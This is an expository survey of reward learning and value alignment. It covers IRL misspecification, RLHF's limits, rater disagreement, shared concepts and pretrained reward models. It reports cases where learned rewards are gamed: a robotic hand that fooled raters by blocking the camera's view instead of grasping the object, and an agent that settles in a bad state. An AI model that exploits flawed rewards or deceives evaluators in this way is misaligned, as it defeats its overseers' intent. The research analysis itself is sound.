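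Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, at Oxford, are more pessimistic. Their 2022 paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a learner using the Boltzmann model can have the wrong β and still rank all policies (rules for choosing actions) correctly. If it needs only the best policy, it can tolerate many more errors, as long as the person's most likely action is always the best one. But none of the standard models guarantees the right answer if the learner is wrong about how much the person discounts future rewards or about how actions change the world. This result applies when the policies must be exactly right, and Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct ones.

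Their follow-up, Skalse and Abate (2024), *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures errors by degree. They conclude that very mild misspecification can still lead to very large errors. The assumptions differ from those behind the optimistic bound:

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | Distance between the rewards' parameters | A distance that is zero only if the rewards rank policies identically |
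| Rewards that best fit the data | Exactly one | Possibly many |
| Condition on behaviour | Strong log-concavity | None of this kind |
| What a guarantee must cover | The average over possible datasets | Every reward under consideration |

The measure of error matters because rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 for the same outcome are numerically close but call for opposite behaviour. Strong log-concavity roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads her to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

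The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues show that some natural biases do limited damage in small tasks, while Skalse and Abate show that this isn't guaranteed in general. The first finding is probably the better guide for a coffee robot with three features, but it is less reassuring for a system that will optimise the learned reward in unfamiliar settings. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small errors in the reward, so they can't bound how badly a system would perform without knowing where it will operate.

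### The choice model in RLHF

In RLHF, developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, the two-option version of the Boltzmann formula. The general worry about a wrong choice model applies here too, but the duplicates problem doesn't carry over directly, because a rater who sees only two responses isn't choosing among many near-copies. The problem could return if raters picked the best of four responses and three of them were almost the same.

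*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies a related fault, in which the learner is wrong about which options the person had. It cites both LESS and Bobu's work on missing features. According to Skalse and Abate, this error can be catastrophic in some cases.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the problems with RLHF, which was then the main method for fine-tuning chatbots. It separated problems that better practice could address from those that would require a different method. In one of its examples, a simulated robotic hand trained on people's judgements of flat images learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of grasping it, because the raters couldn't tell the difference. In another, people who checked model-written summaries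 missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time.

The summaries raise the same ambiguity as the inattentive coffee demonstrations. If raters rarely notice errors, their comparisons will look much like those of raters who don't mind errors, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't show which kind of rater produced them. Casper and colleagues classify people's inability to judge difficult work as a fundamental limitation of RLHF. Telling raters which kind of error to look for might help if they are inattentive, but not if they can't recognise the error.

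Raters can also mislead the learner without making any mistake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes vegetables will keep cooking them when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream.

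They show how this can go badly wrong in an example with three states. An agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0, where each attempt to leave has, say, a 1% chance of success. Once it leaves, it passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of, say, 20, and returns to the common state. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

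Now suppose people compare single steps by where they lead, while the learner assumes they are rating the immediate reward. With unlimited data, the standard method recovers the long-run value of each state instead of its reward. With these figures, and the common state set to zero, the learned rewards are about 18.6 for the intermediate state and 19.8 for the goal. An agent trained on them will stay at the intermediate state once it gets there, because going on to the goal would mean another long wait. It collects a learned reward of about 18.6 per step but a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

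The raters in this example are as rational as the Boltzmann formula requires, but the learner's model of what they are rating is wrong. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for their three-state example. They expect similar trouble where the real goal is hard to revisit and some valuable intermediate state is easy to stay in, but they leave a general theorem for future work. With longer trajectories, the method learns a mixture of reward and value, and they show that even a slight mixture can produce the failure.

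### When raters disagree

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), working in Bobu's group, used this kind of preference data in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*. They studied what an AI agent should do after it has caused harm on a computer, for example by posting a file of sensitive employee data in a public channel. They collected judgements from 230 people on 1,130 pairs of recovery plans. People tended to favour quick, targeted fixes over thorough or long-term ones. Their priorities also varied with the situation. Communication and respect for the user's choices mattered more in mental health settings, and speed mattered more in urban routing.

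Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, they agreed on about 58% of pairs. Li and colleagues see this as real disagreement about what a good recovery is. It could also reflect haste or the difficulty of the task, and two judgements per pair aren't enough to tell which.

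The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't distinguish these possibilities either. If 60% of raters choose plan A over plan B, the formula assigns A a reward about 0.4 higher, whether everyone slightly prefers A or 60% strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. In the second case, the formula describes almost none of the raters correctly, and a system that always picks A will disappoint the 40% who strongly prefer B.

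The noisy judgements were still useful. The team trained a small reward model on them and used it to choose among ten recovery plans for an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. People then compared the agents' full attempts at 50 tasks. The fitted ratings imply that people would prefer the agent with the reward model to the unaided agent 67% of the time. They would prefer the agent to the unaided one 61% of the time when a language model chose the plan using written criteria drawn from people's explanations. Li and colleagues suggest that the reward model did better because it had learned how people's priorities shift with the situation.

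So feedback with low agreement can still improve results for the average rater. The study can't show whether the recoveries were better in ways that raters overlook, because human preference was also the measure of success. Li and colleagues leave it to future work to tailor recovery to people with different priorities.

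## Must a machine share human concepts before it can learn human values?

A robot can have a sound model of how people choose and still learn the wrong value if it describes the situation differently from the person teaching it. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that people and machines must agree on concepts before they can agree on values. Rane and a partly different group repeated the argument in *Concept Alignment* (2024). Bobu and colleagues make a similar case about representations in their survey of robot learning, calling it "unreasonable to assume" that a robot's representation will match a person's without deliberate effort.

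The experiments suggest that a machine learns a person's values much more easily when its representation is close to hers, and that a badly taught representation can lose that advantage. They don't show that learning is impossible without a similar representation, so "prerequisite" is too strong if taken literally.

### Scoring a representation

Bobu and colleagues want four things from a robot's representation. It should capture everything that matters to the person's objective, leave out what doesn't matter, take little human effort to learn, and make sense to people. They combine the first three in a score:

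alignment = −min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

Here φ_R and φ_H are the lists of numbers that the robot and the human use to describe the same situation, and the sum runs over all situations. F is a table of weights that translates the robot's list into the human's, making each translated number a weighted sum of the robot's numbers. The last term is a penalty of λ for every number in the robot's list. The formula accounts for ease of learning by allowing only translations as simple as weighted sums, since a robot would need many labelled examples to learn a complicated one.

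Suppose a person tracks the cup's tilt and its distance from the laptop, while the robot tracks tilt and height. Take four situations that cover every combination of high (+1) and low (−1) values for tilt and laptop distance, with height unrelated to both, and set λ to 0.1. The robot recovers tilt perfectly, but its best guess for laptop distance is always 0. That guess is off by 1 in each situation, so the total squared error is 4.

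| What the robot tracks | Error | Size penalty | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, height | 4 | 0.2 | −4.2 |
| Tilt, height, laptop distance | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Tilt, laptop distance | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Tilt plus distance, tilt minus distance | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The robot that tracks a sum and a difference gets a perfect score, although neither number corresponds to anything the person has in mind. The formula therefore requires only that a simple translation exist between the robot's numbers and the person's concepts, which is a weaker condition than sharing those concepts.

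The score also depends on which situations go into it. If height had risen and fallen with laptop distance in all four situations, the robot that tracks tilt and height would also have scored −0.2. The definition avoids this by covering every possible situation, but anyone who measures alignment has to use a sample. They also can't observe φ_H directly. When Bobu and colleagues calculated scores for earlier experiments, they used features that the experimenters had specified as the truth. They acknowledge that they have no practical method for finding the representation with the best score.

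### Teaching the robot what to notice

If the robot lacks a feature, a person can try to teach it that feature using a method Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues introduced in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020). The person gives a "feature trace", a movement along which the feature's value steadily falls. To teach closeness to the laptop, she might start with the robot's arm right above the laptop and lead the arm away. The robot assumes that the value starts near 1 and ends near 0, unless she gives other values.

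A trace of 10 states puts them all in order, so she provides 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 comparisons in one movement. The robot fits a neural network to them with the Bradley-Terry formula, applied here to how strongly a state expresses the feature rather than how much she likes it. The 45 comparisons contain less information than 45 separate answers would, because the nine between neighbouring states imply the rest.

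A trace doesn't reveal whether she wants the cup near the laptop or far from it. The robot still needs demonstrations or corrections to learn the reward, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes traces as "purely supplementary". In the journal version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a robot that detects a gap during a correction can ask for traces immediately, or the person can teach each feature before she demonstrates the whole task. Either way, she has to know what she is trying to teach. Bobu and colleagues think this is a fair assumption just after a correction, because she presumably knows what she was correcting.

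According to the survey by Bobu and colleagues, rewards built on taught features had about a third of the error of rewards learned from the robot's raw input. But with the noisier features taught by novices and by experts working in a simulator, the error was comparable to that from raw input. This weakens the practical case for teaching features, since novices would be teaching household robots.

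Naming and tracing each feature also takes a lot of work. In SIRL, a method Bobu developed with Rohin Shah and others, people view three movements at a time and pick the two most alike. Their answers are used to train a network to place similar movements close together. In most cases, the resulting representation was better aligned than raw input or the representation of a network trained without human help. With too few answers, though, SIRL's representation was also poorly aligned. The network trained without human help did better than raw input in a simple grid world but no better with a seven-jointed arm, where it failed to separate the features that mattered.

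Raw input is risky because a learner can rely on something that merely accompanies what the person wants, an error researchers call causal confusion. Tien and colleagues, including Dragan, studied it in rewards learned from comparisons (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2023). Some of these rewards predicted held-out preferences almost perfectly, yet produced poor behaviour when a system optimised them. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and missing information all made the confusion worse. Optimisation can expose it by taking the system into situations where the features it relies on no longer match what the person wants.

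### When the person lacks the concept

Rane and colleagues study the reverse case, in which the machine knows something the person doesn't. In their example, a woman wants coffee from her favourite bakery, which is in a courtyard she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant instead. An observer who assumes she knows about the shortcut will conclude that she prefers fast food.

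They tested this in three simulated mazes. The walker preferred one goal, but she didn't know about the shortcuts and could reach it in only one maze, so she went to the other goal twice. A standard learner confidently inferred the wrong preference. A learner that considered whether she knew about the shortcuts inferred the right one, and it did about as well as the standard learner when she did know. When 100 people judged the same routes, their inferences were much closer to the second learner's.

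The paper also derives an upper limit on how much performance can suffer when the learner ignores the person's picture of the world:

performance gap ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · mismatch

γ is the discount factor, R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty, and the mismatch measures how far her beliefs about the results of her actions are from the truth. If γ is 0.9, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and she thinks an open door is locked, the mismatch is 2 and the limit is 180. But no two policies in such a task can differ by more than 20, so here the limit is too loose to be informative. The simulations are better evidence that the problem is real.

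They are weaker evidence that concepts must be shared. The successful learner only had to consider that the walker might see the maze differently. It kept its own knowledge of the shortcuts and didn't have to teach them to her. It also had a short list of ways she might see the maze, and one maze in which she could reach her favourite goal without a shortcut. If she had taken the detour in every maze, both explanations would have fitted her behaviour, much as indifference and inattention both fitted the coffee demonstrations.

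### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

The claim that concepts come before values could mean that the machine's representation must be able to express those values, that it must make them easy to learn, or that it must resemble the way people think.

To learn a value, a machine almost always has to be able to express it. A robot that works only from video cannot tell a gentle grip from a crushing one until the damage is visible. Liang and colleagues list contact forces and grasp stability among the things that Robometer, their video-based reward model, cannot observe directly. But a machine with rich enough sensors can meet this requirement without any human-like concepts. Bobu and colleagues grant that raw observations contain "complete information" in theory, if the sensors pick up enough.

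Their argument is mainly about how easily a robot can learn what people value. Suppose the robot records the cup's position along a line, with the laptop at 0. A cup at −1 and a cup at +1 are equally far from the laptop, but multiplying position by any weight gives them opposite scores. The robot has all the information it needs to work out the distance, but must first learn to ignore the sign. With thousands of pixels, it has far more such patterns to learn, and many more false ones happen to fit a few demonstrations. More data can help, so the claim is about how much data the robot needs and how well it will generalise.

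Resemblance is the hardest of the three to defend as a requirement. The robot that tracks sums and differences shows that a machine doesn't need human categories if someone can translate between them and its own numbers. A user can inspect human-like features, name a missing one and correct a mistake. Those are good reasons to want shared concepts, but they don't show that a machine needs them to learn values.

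### Do pretrained models already have the concepts?

The main objection to Bobu's programme is that large pretrained models may have made much of it unnecessary. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of spilled drinks and broken laptops, so perhaps nobody needs to teach it what a laptop is or why coffee is bad for one. Bobu's own group now relies on what these models learn in training.

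In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) describe a robot arm's surroundings with 19 numbers, such as the positions of the gripper, the laptop and the person. Given an instruction like "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which numbers matter. During training, the method randomly changes the others and penalises the reward model if its output changes. A reward model given the same instructions but trained without this step needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

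The penalty is deliberately soft. When the team deleted the supposedly irrelevant numbers instead, the language model's mistakes did much more damage, because the reward model could never recover a relevant number that had been deleted. Such mistakes were common with vague instructions. If the user said only "Stay away", 53% of the numbers that the language model marked as relevant were relevant, compared with 79% for clear instructions. The figure for vague instructions rose to 71% when another language model first compared the demonstration with the shortest path and guessed what the user meant. Its guesses included the right meaning 76% of the time, in a test with only three objects to stay near or avoid.

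On a real robot arm, using the language model's choices reduced regret by 45% compared with the version without masks, while perfect choices reduced it by 59%, so the language model provided most of the benefit of perfect choices. But the researchers had already reduced the scene to 19 meaningful numbers, and two experts gave all 1,200 demonstrations.

A newer system, FLEX, edits the features themselves. Bobu led the work, according to Chu's *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (2026), and Ilia Sucholutsky, who co-wrote both of Rane's papers, is a co-author. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes how FLEX responds to "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model adds distance from the laptop to the robot's features, broadens it to cover all electronics, and removes a feature about a wooden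 bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. Nathan Dennler, another co-author, told Chu that language models have picked up the idea that "liquids plus devices leads to things not working."

FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in seven grid-world scenarios, on a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. When the same language model rewrote the whole feature list in one step, the scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99. The language model had the same knowledge in both cases, so the difference came from how the researchers used it. In a separate test, 12 people typed corrections for a simulated arm and rated FLEX as better at understanding their intent than a method that only added features (p = 0.006) and one that only removed them (p = 0.031).

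The experimenters told participants what to aim for, so the study didn't test anyone's own preferences. The goals were common sense: keep coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from paper, and a bowling ball away from glass. The FLEX paper says that the method "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences. If the wooden bowl had belonged to the user's grandmother, removing it from the features would have been a mistake, and the language model's training text wouldn't have included that fact. Pretrained concepts therefore seem most useful for values that nearly everyone shares, whereas Bobu was originally worried about people whose preferences differ.

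General-purpose reward models judge a robot's video directly, without a list of features. One of them, Robometer, starts from a pretrained model that handles images and text. When Liang and colleagues replaced that pretrained model with a smaller network of another design, Robometer almost completely lost its ability to rank failed, partial and successful attempts in unfamiliar settings. The rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.01, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Some of the drop may come from the new network's size and design, but the result fits the view that pretraining supplies useful concepts.

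But the pretrained model needed a lot of further training to judge whether a robot had done its job, whatever it knew about drawers and cups. The team also trained the original pretrained model on 11,000 recordings of robot successes and failures, and its rank correlation on that kind of data was only 0.10. Robometer, whose earlier training on robot recordings had included many failures, reached 0.44 without training on those 11,000 recordings and 0.80 after training on them.

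Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, a project without Bobu, reached a similar conclusion. They asked 22 models to score 2,831 robot attempts from 1 to 5. Their own model was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.67 points, and no model did well across all the robots and scenes. They then trained a real arm on two tasks with rewards from three sources, and ran 20 trials of each:

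| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Google designed Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for robotics, yet it gave full marks to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. The model surely had the concept of an open drawer, in the sense that it could have explained the term, but it failed to apply the concept to the attempts it was scoring. The general models in this comparison date from 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of newer models. But the difference between explaining a concept and applying it still matters, because a reward model has to recognise when a value is met or violated, not just describe it.

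### Understanding a value and pursuing it

Alignment researchers disagree about how much it helps if a model understands human values. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. If so, developers have something close to a usable statement of human values, which some alignment researchers had expected to be very hard to obtain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier arguments were among those Barnett discussed, replied that he had always expected a capable AI to understand what people value, and that the hard part is getting it to care.

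The robot studies support Barnett's view insofar as pretrained models save people a lot of teaching, but the errors in *RoboReward* and the trouble with personal preferences show that the models' judgements can still be unreliable. The studies can't test Yudkowsky's objection. In Masked IRL and FLEX, the language model helps to build the reward, and a separate planner looks for the path that scores best. If the arm brings the coffee too close to the laptop, the reward may be wrong or the planner may have searched badly. The planner cannot understand what the user wants and pursue something else, because its only goal is the reward that the researchers give it.
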